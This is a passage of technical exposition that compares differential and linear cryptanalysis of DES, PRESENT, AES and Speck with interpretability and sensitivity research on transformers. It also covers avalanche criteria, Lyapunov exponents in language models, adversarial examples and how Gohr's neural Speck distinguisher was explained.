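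In DES the problem is mild, because a single trail usually dominates. Daemen and Rijmen note that many modern ciphers have no dominant trail. PRESENT's designers calculated that an attack using the best single trail over 28 rounds would require about 2⁸⁴ known plaintexts, but a 64-bit block allows only 2⁶⁴. Cryptanalysts have since attacked 26 of PRESENT's 31 rounds by using many linear approximations at once.

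### DES and its unpublished criteria

IBM developed DES around 1974, and it became a US standard in 1977. It encrypts 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key in 16 rounds. For about 15 years, nobody published an attack on the full cipher that was faster than trying keys, which takes about 2⁵⁵ encryptions because a symmetry halves the search.

Biham and Shamir (1993) gave the first in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*. It needs 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker chooses and gets the key holder to encrypt. The trail covers 13 rounds. Three neighbouring S-boxes are active in every second round, and the probability that all three produce an output difference of zero is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Over six such rounds, the probability falls to about 2⁻⁴⁷. The attacker can discard more than 99.9% of the ciphertexts as soon as they appear, and the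 remaining computation amounts to about 2³⁷ encryptions. The attack needs 2⁴⁷ plaintexts if the key changes often, but about two and a half times as many against one typical fixed key, a sign that the trail's probability varies from key to key.

Matsui's linear method works with known plaintexts, which the attacker only has to observe. His initial estimate for the full cipher was also 2⁴⁷. In *The First Experimental Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1994), Matsui described and carried out an improved version that needs 2⁴³ known plaintexts. Twelve computers took forty days to generate the plaintexts and ciphertexts and ten more to find the complete 56-bit key. *On the Complexity of Matsui's Attack* (Junod, 2001) still described linear cryptanalysis as the most powerful attack on DES.

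Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, disclosed in 1994 that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, before Biham and Shamir discovered it. The team called it the "T attack" and built DES to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency, IBM kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Outsiders had long suspected IBM of hiding a trap door, but Coppersmith said the secrecy concealed the cipher's strengths.

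He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his account can be partly verified, because anyone can check whether the published S-boxes satisfy the criteria. Martin Hellman and colleagues had already worked out several of them from the tables in 1976. One criterion requires that when two inputs differ in a single bit, the outputs differ in at least two. Another allows at most 8 of the 32 pairs with a given input difference to share an output difference, which caps the probability of any output difference at 1/4. Together with rules for rearranging bits, the criteria ensure that most trails average at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round. The exception is the pattern with three neighbouring active S-boxes in alternate rounds. The designers had identified this pattern as the analyst's best option and arranged the S-boxes to minimise its probability. Biham and Shamir's attack uses the same pattern,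 with the probability the designers had accepted.

DES has a weaker defence against linear attacks. Its designers required that no single output bit of an S-box be too close to a parity of input bits. Coppersmith said they should have extended the rule to parities of several output bits, but as far as he could remember they had not. Their rule did not cover Matsui's −5/8 approximation, which uses all four output bits.

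### Forcing trails to be wide

The designers of AES knew about both attacks from the start and could openly design the cipher to resist them. Daemen and Rijmen (1999) submitted it under its original name in *The Rijndael Block Cipher* and gave reasons for each component.

Daemen and Rijmen wanted the AES S-box to have low uniformity and high nonlinearity. Uniformity is the largest entry in the difference table, excluding the trivial entry for two equal inputs. Here it is 4 out of 256, so no output difference has a probability above 2⁻⁶. High nonlinearity means that every correlation is small, and here none exceeds 2⁻³ in size. They achieved both by replacing each byte with its multiplicative inverse in an arithmetic of 256 elements. The inverse alone has a very simple algebraic formula, which might allow other attacks, so they added a second step that complicates the formula without changing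 either maximum.

Daemen and Rijmen put even more care into spreading differences. A byte is active if the two messages differ in it. The MixColumns step mixes the four bytes of a column, and its branch number is the smallest possible total number of active bytes in its input and output, for any nonzero difference. One active byte can spread to at most four, so the branch number cannot exceed 5, and they chose a matrix that reaches 5.

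The branch number leads to a short proof about four rounds:

- Any active column has at least 5 active bytes, counting those that enter MixColumns and those that leave it.
- Take an active column in the second round. ShiftRows has collected its incoming bytes from different columns of the first round, and will send its outgoing bytes to different columns of the third. The first and third rounds together therefore have at least 5 active columns.
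- Each of these columns has at least 5 active bytes around it. The bytes around a first-round column pass through S-boxes in rounds one and two, and those around a third-round column in rounds three and four, so no byte counts twice. The total is at least 5 × 5 = 25 active S-boxes.

The minimum of 25 active S-boxes over four rounds is attainable. A difference that starts in one byte can spread to 4 bytes, then to all 16, and then shrink back to 4, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 4 = 25. Each active S-box contributes a factor of at most 2⁻⁶, so no four-round trail has a probability above 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The same argument holds for parities, so no four-round linear trail has a correlation above 2⁻⁷⁵. Using one would again take about 2¹⁵⁰ texts, more than the 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit block. Daemen and Rijmen call this design approach the wide trail strategy.

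| | DES | PRESENT | AES-128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-box, bits in and out | 6 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 |
| Largest difference probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Active S-boxes in any differential trail | Average of 1.6 per round, with one exception | At least 10 in five rounds | At least 25 in four rounds |
| Rounds | 16 | 31 | 10 |

PRESENT can't use this method of spreading, because its only linear step besides adding the key is a rearrangement of bits. Its security therefore depends more on its S-box. Bogdanov and colleagues required, as IBM had, that a change in one input bit never change only one output bit, and they limited the correlation between any single input bit and any single output bit to 1/4. AES relies so heavily on spreading that the choice of S-box hardly matters. An invertible eight-bit S-box picked at random typically has a largest difference probability between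 2⁻⁵ and 2⁻⁴, and Daemen and Rijmen thought that even an average one would probably give enough protection. When a cipher's structure doesn't allow a simple argument for the minimum number of active S-boxes, designers can have a solver search for the trail with the fewest. *Bounds for the Minimum Number of Active S-boxes in LS-Designs* treats the two approaches as complementary.

The bound of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ applies to the probability of a single trail, averaged over keys. Under any particular key, that probability is either zero or at least 2⁻¹²⁷, because only 2¹²⁷ pairs of plaintexts have a given difference. A trail can therefore average 2⁻¹⁵⁰ or less only if it is possible for at most about one key in eight million. Daemen and Rijmen proved in 2007 that nearly every AES trail over four or more rounds has one fixed probability for some keys and zero for the rest. Five years earlier, their *AES and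 the Wide Trail Design Strategy* had described the probability of a trail as independent of the key.

Trails with the same start and end also add up. The proven limit for four rounds, counting all trails together, is about 2⁻⁹⁶, which is far above 2⁻¹⁵⁰ but still very small. Baignères and Vaudenay (2005) studied an idealised AES with independent random S-boxes and found a "huge cumulative effect" from its many trails, but proved that four inner rounds were still enough to resist both differential and linear cryptanalysis. The strongest attacks on AES that Daemen and Rijmen knew of in 2002 exploited the cipher's arrangement in bytes instead of using either method, and reached six or seven rounds.

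### Paths through a transformer

Interpretability researchers also break a long computation into paths, multiply local effects along each path, and add up the paths. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), for small transformers that had attention but no MLPs. Once you know how strongly each token attends to the others, each attention layer acts linearly. Write H₁ and H₂ for what two layers add, and 1 for the residual connection that carries everything else forward. The two layers together compute

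(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) = 1 + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁.

The four terms are the path that skips both layers, the two paths through only one, and the path through both. Each H is a sum over attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. With 12 heads per layer and the option to skip the layer, there are 13² = 169 paths through two layers and about 23 trillion through twelve. Elhage and colleagues found that in their two-layer model, paths through at most one head accounted for most of the effect on the output. Cryptanalysts looking for a dominant trail similarly hope that one trail accounts for most of the effect they are measuring.

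Attribution graphs extend the idea to large language models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a substitute for a model's MLPs, built from features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they fixed the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values they took in the original model. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, plus error terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong. They drew these contributions as a graph, pruned the weak ones, and tested what was left by changing features in the original model.

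The likeness between paths and trails is an interpretation, since neither paper derives its method from cryptanalysis and the cryptanalytic papers above are only about ciphers. But the algebra matches in that a trail's correlation is a product of local correlations, just as a path's effect is a product of local linear effects. In both cases, the total is a signed sum of these products, so terms can cancel.

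A correlation in PRESENT's table is an average over all 16 inputs and stays the same whatever message the cipher encrypts, whereas the weights in an attribution graph apply to only one prompt. The two-unit XOR network, whose output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows why the weights must depend on the input. On input 10 the second unit is off, so x₁ acts only through the first unit, with weight 1. On input 11 both units are on, so x₁ has an effect of 1 along one path and −2 along the other, for a total of −1, and the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂ = 0. Each set of path effects is exact for its own input and wrong for the other.

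The word "linear" means different things in cryptanalysis and interpretability. Cryptanalysts count XOR as linear because its output always equals the parity of its two input bits, a correlation of 1. In neural network research, XOR is the standard example of a nonlinear function, so an analysis that is simple under one definition can be hopeless under the other.

Random round keys also give cryptanalysts a reason to multiply averages across rounds, because they make the values entering one round look nearly unrelated to what happened in the previous round. That reason doesn't apply to networks. Their layers receive closely related activations by design, and their inputs are ordinary text, for which nobody can list all the cases or assign exact probabilities. Path methods avoid the problem by fixing the prompt, which leaves no chance events to multiply but makes the results less general.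 They also take the attention weights as given, although these are often a large part of what needs explaining. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues separately expanded the attention scores into paths.

Finally, a cryptanalyst who finds one strong trail can use it to distinguish the cipher from random without accounting for the other trails, provided they don't cancel it. Someone explaining a network's answer has to show that the paths they left out add up to little. The designers of AES can prove limits that apply to every trail, but no comparable theorem covers the paths that researchers prune from an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes for pruning by adding up the absolute values of influences, so two strong paths that cancel each other both count as important. This helps keep both in the graph, but it makes the share of influence that survives pruning a poor measure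 of how much of the answer the graph explains. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

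## The avalanche effect and the sensitivity of trained networks

A differential trail gives the probability of one chain of differences. Cipher designers also use a cruder test, in which they flip one input bit and count how many output bits change. The same test can be run on a neural network without looking inside it, and researchers have learned a good deal this way about which functions transformers favour. But the count measures how sensitive a function is to changes in its input, which has little to do with how hard the function is to explain.

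### Avalanche criteria for ciphers

Horst Feistel, who designed ciphers at IBM, introduced the avalanche effect in his 1973 Scientific American article *Cryptography and Computer Privacy*. A cipher shows this effect if flipping one input bit flips half of the output bits on average. *Structured Design of Substitution-Permutation Encryption Networks* (Kam and Davida, 1979) added completeness, which requires every output bit to depend on every input bit. Neither property implies the other. For example, if half of a function's output bits are constant and each of the others is the parity of the whole input, flipping any input bit changes exactly half of the output bits, but the function isn't complete.

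Webster and Tavares (1986), in *On the Design of S-Boxes*, combined the two ideas in the strict avalanche criterion, which requires each output bit to change with probability 1/2 whenever a single input bit flips. To test this, they take a random input, flip each of its bits in turn, record which output bits change, and repeat for many inputs. The results form a dependence matrix, where each entry is the fraction of trials in which flipping a given input bit changed a given output bit. In a complete function no entry is zero, and under the strict criterion every entry is close to 1/2.

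PRESENT's S-box fails the strict criterion. Flipping input bit 0 gives one of four output differences, which in binary are 0011, 0111, 1001 and 1101, so output bit 0 always changes and the other three each change half the time. Webster and Tavares found that the S-boxes of DES fail too, with output bits changing with probabilities from 0.43 to 0.93. But repeating the rounds of a cipher can make up for this. For the keys they tried, DES as a whole met the criterion after about six rounds.

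Good S-boxes don't guarantee good mixing either. Webster and Tavares built a 64-bit cipher with three rounds of four-bit S-boxes that met the criterion, wired to guarantee completeness. When one input bit was flipped, each output bit changed with a probability of only 1/8. Since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, this wiring gives each input bit exactly one path to each output bit. A change must pass through three S-boxes along that path, with a probability of 1/2 at each. They called this avalanche damping. With random wiring, the cipher met the criterion after about 12 rounds.

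The strict criterion is much more demanding than completeness. Webster and Tavares checked all 12,870 four-bit functions that output 1 for exactly half of their inputs. Of these, 12,618 depend on all four bits, but only 1,368 meet the strict criterion. Lloyd points out in *Counting Functions Satisfying a Higher Order Strict Avalanche Criterion* that a function meeting the strict criterion has no good approximation that uses fewer bits. A formula that ignores a bit gives the same answer before and after that bit is flipped, so it must be wrong for one of the two inputs whenever the flip changes the function's output. Since this happens half the time, the formula can be right for at most 75% of inputs.

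Some very simple functions still pass. For example, the majority function on three bits passes because flipping any one bit changes the result exactly when the other two differ, which happens half the time. But flipping all three bits always changes the result, and differential cryptanalysis easily detects this because it also tests flips of several bits at once.

### Sensitivity on five bits

For a function with a yes-or-no output, the sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. It equals the sum of the function's entries in the dependence matrix, so a function of n bits that meets the strict criterion has an average sensitivity of n/2.

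| Function of five bits | Average sensitivity | Inputs, out of 32, where no single flip matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1.875 | 12 |
| Random function, on average | 2.5 | 1 |
| Parity | 5 | 0 |

A single flip can change the majority only when the bits are split three to two. This is the case for 20 of the 32 inputs, and for each of them flipping any of the three bits on the winning side changes the result, so an average of 20 × 3/32 = 1.875 flips per input change the output. For a random function, a coin toss decides each of the 32 outputs, so each of the five possible flips changes the output half the time.

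An avalanche score doesn't measure how hard a function is to read. Parity has the highest possible score and one of the shortest descriptions. A random function scores half as much, but there is usually no better way to describe it than to list its outputs. The strict avalanche criterion does exclude parity, because it requires an output bit to flip with probability 1/2, and a bit that always flips is as predictable as one that never does.

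Average sensitivity is closely related to the linear approximations of the previous section. Write c for a function's correlation with the parity of a set of bits, and k for the number of bits in the set. Then

average sensitivity = the sum of c² × k over all sets of bits.

The squares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the sizes of the parities that the function correlates with. The majority of three bits has a correlation of magnitude 1/2 with each single bit and with the parity of all three, which gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5. A function with low average sensitivity must have most of this weight on small parities, which are the easiest to search. On 40 bits, only 820 of the roughly one trillion parities involve one or two bits.

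### Why transformers favour insensitive functions

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. The first tests used untrained networks, usually on 20-bit inputs. If all functions were equally likely, nearly every network would have an average sensitivity close to 10. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while LSTMs had higher sensitivity, though still lower than that of random functions. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, sensitivity was low for both types and lower for transformers.

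Next they trained both types to memorise random labels for 1,000 strings of 40 bits. Many functions fit such a training set but can differ on the other strings. Both types became more sensitive during training, but the transformers ended up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

The two types also differed in what they could learn. Given 30,000 examples of the parity of 4 bits out of 40, transformers generalised almost perfectly, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the training data but did little better than chance on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs did well and transformers struggled. Bhattamishra and colleagues don't claim that the bias towards low sensitivity directly explains the transformers' success with sparse parities. They also report that transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions on two datasets of film reviews, so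 the evidence for the bias comes mainly from artificial tasks.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proposes a mechanism for this difficulty. Attention takes averages, so without normalisation, flipping one of n input bits changes the activations at other positions by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this small change until it reverses the output, either with large weights or by letting the normalisation step divide by a number close to zero. Either way, the result depends on a delicate balance between weights.

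They proved that this makes the trained network fragile. If a transformer computes a function with outputs of +1 and −1, and its weights are changed by a tiny random amount, then for very long inputs the expected squared change in the output is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. This ratio is 1 for parity, but it tends to zero for majority, whose average sensitivity grows like √n. Solutions for parity therefore lie in narrow minima of the loss, which training is unlikely to find.

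Hahn and Rofin tested this on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, training ten networks for each function and length and then adding noise to the weights. The damage grew steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew for majority, copying the first bit and taking the mean. The problem disappeared when the network output a running parity after each bit. Each step then depended on only two bits, the previous result and the next input, and the solutions stayed robust even for inputs of about 300 bits. A cipher similarly reaches high sensitivity through many steps that each do little.

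The theorem describes the limit of very long inputs and the shape of the error surface, not the course of training. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) replaced average sensitivity with a profile that counts the inputs at each level of sensitivity. They proved that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many inputs of low sensitivity. Neither parity nor copying the first bit has any inputs of sensitivity zero, as the last column of the table shows. The researchers conclude that transformers cannot learn either function for arbitrarily long inputs. But Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned to copy a single bit from strings of up to 700 bits, so this limitation may matter only for inputs much longer than those in the experiments.

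In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of small transformers and large language models. Only the sensitivity theory concerned what training can find, rather than what some choice of weights could compute. None of the seven explained all the results. On parity, transformers failed to fit even their training examples, which supports Hahn and Rofin's view that the obstacle lies in training.

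The bias toward low sensitivity can also do harm. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) considers training data in which noise has flipped some input bits, while the labels still come from the clean bits. For most functions, the best predictor from the noisy bits is less sensitive than the true function. The paper argues that a transformer with this bias will therefore tend to miss the true function, even when the data would be enough to identify it. Outside Boolean functions, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues that linked lower sensitivity to better robustness and to flatter regions of the error surface.

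### How small changes grow or fade across layers

Sensitivity measures only how a change in the input affects the output, but researchers can also follow the change from layer to layer, as cryptanalysts do from round to round. Poole and colleagues (2016) showed that deep networks with random weights fall into two phases. In the ordered phase, nearby inputs become more alike with each layer, and in the chaotic phase they move apart. Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) found that very deep networks are easiest to train near the boundary between the two phases.

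The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent λ. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) defines it by

size of change after L layers ≈ initial size × e^(λL).

With λ = 0.1, a change grows about twentyfold over 30 layers, and with λ = −0.1 it shrinks to about a twentieth. A cipher resembles a chaotic network, except that no change in a cipher can be smaller than one flipped bit, while a change in a network can start so small that it grows for many layers and is still too small to matter.

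*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured these exponents in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Each exponent measures stretching in the direction that a layer stretches most, after allowing for the overall growth of the activations. Before training, the exponent in the smaller model fell from 1.20 in the first layer (stretching by a factor of 3.3) to 0.53 in the last (a factor of 1.7). Early in training it fell further in the deepest layers, and later it rose in every layer. These figures don't show how much a layer stretches a typical change, because most changes don't point in the direction of greatest stretch.

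Larger changes have more orderly effects. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in small steps between the activations of two prompts after the first layer, running the rest of the model at each step. For unrelated prompts, the output stayed almost constant, jumped somewhere near the middle, then stayed almost constant again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. Untrained models had none, and their output changed at a nearly even rate. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

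Stable regions could make trained networks easier to read. One jump between regions typically coincided with hundreds or thousands of internal units switching on or off, so a description in terms of regions could be far shorter than one that tracks every unit. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did find such plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and used them to look for features. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction and recorded the threshold angle at which activations near the end of the model changed by more than a set amount. They then tried mixtures of two directions. If only the size of a change matters, mixtures behave like pure directions once each direction is scaled by its own threshold, which corresponds to p = 2 in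 their formula. If p is higher, the model responds less to mixtures, and the sine of the threshold angle for an even mixture is larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

Directions obtained by comparing pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", had a median p of 2.30, compared with 2.02 for random directions. The difference appeared in six models but is small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture has to go only about 5% further. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true figure may be higher. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features. They suggest that the network corrects small errors while staying responsive to features, though they acknowledge that plateaus may have another cause. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p did not reliably find features.

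Rounding errors are smaller still. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes an "avalanche effect" in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, where tiny changes either vanish or grow rapidly. Most of the changes made to a prompt's numerical representation had no effect, because rounding absorbed them. A few produced output changes more than a million times as large as the input change, partly because the input changes were so small. The largest shift listed in the final activations is about 0.015, and in three of the four combinations of model and dataset the maximum is below 0.0004. Shifts of this size can change which token is chosen when two candidates are nearly tied. Around one such tie, neighbouring points on a very fine grid gave different winners about 16% of the time.

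Researchers do not yet agree on where in a model the growth happens. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changes mostly shrank in the shallow layers of one model and grew in the deeper ones, but its example uses a single short sentence and changes much larger than rounding errors.

Repeating a function can turn small differences into large ones. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a loop that feeds a model's numerical output back into it, so the same function runs repeatedly, much like a cipher's round. Processing a request alongside different requests changes the rounding slightly. The resulting differences typically shrank when the loop had settled into a cycle and grew when it was chaotic. In a test on 128 additions, the rounding differences changed 47% of a small model's answers, but only 0.8%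 when the researchers removed the accumulated difference before every step.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope described such attacks on image classifiers as exactly the avalanche property, which is typical of ciphers but unwanted in networks.

Small input changes can greatly alter the output of both a good cipher and a trained network, but such changes are harder to find in a network. Flipping any input bit works in a good cipher, whereas most changes of the same size have little effect on a network, so an attacker has to search for one that works. Take a classifier that adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Changing every pixel by 0.01, up or down at random, typically moves the total by about 1. If the attacker matches the direction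 of each change to the sign of the weight, the total moves by 100. Someone who measured sensitivity by averaging over random changes would miss this weakness almost entirely.

Pope did not extend the comparison to attackers, but in both fields they look for rare exceptions that don't show up in an average. A differential cryptanalyst looks for input differences that fail to cause an avalanche, while someone attacking a classifier looks for ones that do.

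### Inspecting a network with an avalanche score

Someone inspecting a network could begin with a dependence matrix. If flipping an input bit never changes the output, whatever the values of the other bits, then the output doesn't depend on that bit. Large entries show which bits to trace first. The individual entries are more useful than their sum, the average sensitivity, which is 1 both for a network that copies the first bit and for one that copies the fifth.

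A score can also refute an explanation. The majority function on five bits has an average sensitivity of 1.875, so a network with a measured average of 2.5 is not computing it. A score of 1.875 would be consistent with majority but would not confirm it, since other functions have the same score. The score also doesn't show how the network computes its output. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, where two kinds of corrupted text can change the output in similar ways while disrupting different components.

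It is also unclear what counts as a small change to text. Cipher designers can treat all the bits of a block alike and aim for each output bit to flip with probability 1/2 when any one input bit is flipped. A language model should usually ignore a misspelling, but it should respond to an added "not". No single target for sensitivity suits both changes, and averaging over them mixes useful sensitivity with fragility.

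Rare behaviour is the hardest to detect. Suppose a network behaves normally unless 20 particular input bits are all 1. The function that detects this trigger has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004, because flipping one bit can change its output for only 21 of the 1,048,576 settings of those bits. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has less than a one in five chance of including any of the 21. But a single unit, ReLU(x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19), can implement the whole detector, and someone reading the weights might notice it.

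## A network that recognises weakened Speck encryption, and how it was explained

A one-unit detector is easy to read once someone has found it. In 2019 Aron Gohr, of the German information security agency BSI, trained a much larger detector, a network of about 100,000 parameters that recognises the output of a shortened version of the cipher Speck. It did slightly better than any test that used differences alone, and at first nobody knew why. Over the next seven years several groups worked out what information it uses, mostly through differential cryptanalysis.

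### Speck and its carries

The US National Security Agency published Speck in 2013 as a family of ciphers for small devices. Speck32/64, the smallest, encrypts 32-bit blocks with a 64-bit key in 22 rounds. It has no S-box. Each round splits the block into 16-bit halves l and r and computes

new l = ((l rotated right by 7) + r) ⊕ k

new r = (r rotated left by 2) ⊕ new l,

where k is the round key and + is ordinary addition of whole numbers, dropping any carry out of the top bit. Rotation and XOR are linear, so the addition supplies all the nonlinearity, and it does so through carries.

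The four-bit numbers 0100 and 0101 differ only in the lowest bit. Adding 0010 to each gives 0110 and 0111, which still differ only in that bit. Adding 0011 instead gives 0111 and 1000, which differ in all four bits, because the changed bit caused a carry that reached the highest bit. For random numbers, a one-bit difference stays in one bit with probability 1/2, spreads to two bits with probability 1/4, to three with probability 1/8, and so on until there are no more bits to spread to.

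### Gohr's network and the masking test

In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Gohr (2019) gave the network pairs of ciphertexts to classify as real or random. A pair is real if its two plaintexts differed in one particular bit of the left half, and random if the second plaintext was chosen at random. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as "real".

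The input is a grid of four rows, one for each half of each ciphertext, and 16 columns, one for each bit position. The first layer combines the four bits in each column in 32 different ways. Up to ten residual blocks then combine neighbouring columns, three at a time, and a small MLP turns the result into a score. Training used ten million pairs. Bacuieti and colleagues found that one residual block did about as well as ten on seven and eight rounds, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2024).

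Gohr compared the network with the full difference table for the same starting difference, which gives a probability for each of the roughly four billion possible ciphertext differences. A classifier based on the table labels a pair real if the table gives its difference a higher probability than it would have for a random pair. Few ciphers allow such a thorough comparison. Even here, computing the tables for up to eight rounds took about 300 days of processor time and about 35 GB of storage for each round, according to Gohr's code repository, *deep speck*.

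The network beat the table at every length from five to eight rounds, although at eight rounds both were barely better than guessing. This was a surprise, since Bruce Schneier had written in his textbook *Applied Cryptography* (Gohr quoted a 2015 edition) that neural networks do not work well in "the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography".

The table already contained everything about the ciphertext difference, so the network had to be using something else, unless the table was inaccurate, which it could be because Gohr's calculation treats the rounds as independent. To test this, Gohr took a real pair (C, C′) and masked it by XORing a random 32-bit string M into both ciphertexts. M cancels out of the difference, just as a round key does, but it makes the ciphertexts themselves random. He then used the trained networks, without retraining, to tell real pairs from masked ones.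 A classifier that looked only at the difference would give a pair the same score before and after masking, so it would be right half the time. The five-round network was right 70.7% of the time.

| Rounds | Difference table | Network | Network telling real pairs from masked ones | Network trained on differences only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 70.7% | 90.6% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 60.6% | 75.4% |
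| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 50.7% | |

The last column comes from *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* by Benamira, Gerault and colleagues (2021). They trained new networks on C ⊕ C′ instead of the two ciphertexts, and the advantage over the table disappeared. The extra information must therefore lie in the values of the ciphertexts.

Gohr also used the network in an attack that recovered keys from 11-round Speck about 200 times faster than the previous record. The full cipher has 22 rounds.

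### Looking one and two rounds back

Benamira and colleagues took the real five-round pairs that the network scored above 0.9 and found the thousand most common ciphertext differences among them. For each difference, they generated 10,000 random pairs with that difference and ran the network on them. The network accepted about 75% of the pairs for most differences, but only 37% or 38% for a few that were just as common. The ciphertext difference alone therefore did not determine whether the network accepted a pair.

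The researchers had generated the data themselves, so they had the key for every pair. They decrypted the high-scoring pairs by one or two rounds and listed the differences at those points. They then made new pairs with these earlier differences and encrypted them up to round five under fresh random keys. The network accepted 99% or 100% of the new pairs for almost every difference they tried. Its decisions followed the difference after three or four rounds much more closely than the difference after five, although its input contains no intermediate states.

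In the high-scoring pairs, some bits of the difference after three rounds almost always had the same value. Real pairs with scores below 0.1 showed almost no such bias. Benamira and colleagues identified twelve predictable bits, with an asterisk for a bit that may take either value:

left half 10\*\*\*\*\*00\*\*\*\*\*00, right half 10\*\*\*\*\*00\*\*\*\*\*10.

About 88% of real pairs fit this pattern after three rounds, compared with one in 4,096 random differences. Two rounds later, the network accepted 99.3% of the pairs that had fitted. It accepted about 90.4% of real pairs overall, so it must have accepted only about a quarter of the real pairs that did not fit.

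They derived the pattern from carries. In the first round, rotation moves the single differing bit to the top of the left half, where a carry has nowhere to go. The difference after one round is therefore certain: the top bit of each half. In the second round, rotation moves the left half's differing bit from the top down to bit 8, counting from 0 on the right. Now the addition can carry, and the left half's difference becomes one of these:

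| Difference in the left half after two rounds | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1000000100000000 | 1/2 |
| 1000001100000000 | 1/4 |
| 1000011100000000 | 1/8 |
| Longer carries | 1/8 in total |

Bits 0 to 7 never differ and bit 8 always does. Bit 9 differs half the time, bit 10 a quarter of the time and bit 11 an eighth of the time. So the unreliable bits lie just to the left of a bit that differs, and those further away remain predictable. Later rounds rotate the halves and add new carries, but Benamira and colleagues estimate that the unreliable bits take three or four rounds to spread through the block. A strong pattern therefore remains at round three for a five-round network to detect.

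This account also explains why Gohr's starting difference works better than one that a cryptanalyst looking for a single trail would prefer. The alternative begins a five-round trail of probability 2⁻⁹, sixteen times that of the best five-round trail from Gohr's difference, but a network trained on it reached only 75.85% accuracy. Gohr's difference gives the most probable trails over three or four rounds, which should be what matters if the network relies on earlier rounds.

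Benamira and colleagues also checked whether a network of this kind could detect the pattern. They took pairs with and without it, encrypted them for two more rounds, and trained a one-block version of the network to tell them apart, which it did with 96.6% accuracy. The pattern is therefore still detectable after two rounds, but this doesn't show that Gohr's original network computes it as a separate step.

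### Two rebuilt classifiers

A correct explanation of a classifier should let someone build another classifier that makes the same decisions. Benamira and colleagues did this in two ways.

One of their rebuilds uses only cryptanalysis. It undoes the last round under each possible setting of the relevant key bits, looks up the resulting difference in an approximate table for one round fewer, and averages the probabilities. They estimated the table from ten million pairs, as many as Gohr used for training. The rebuild reached 92.98% at five rounds and 78.79% at six, practically equal to the network. At seven rounds it reached 60.28%, which closes slightly less than half of the gap between the difference table and the network.

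The rebuild and the network gave the same answer for 97.6% of five-round pairs. This is a close match, since two classifiers with 93% accuracy would agree on only about 87% of pairs if their errors were unrelated. But the rebuild and the network disagree on 2.4% of pairs, which is more than the network's advantage of 1.8 percentage points over the difference table, so agreement alone can't show that the rebuild captures the source of that advantage. Their equal accuracy is better evidence. The rebuild also works very differently from the network. It performs 8,192 one-round decryptions for every pair, while the network makes a single pass of about 137,000 multiplications. The rebuild's success therefore shows what information is sufficient for the task, but not how the network extracts it.

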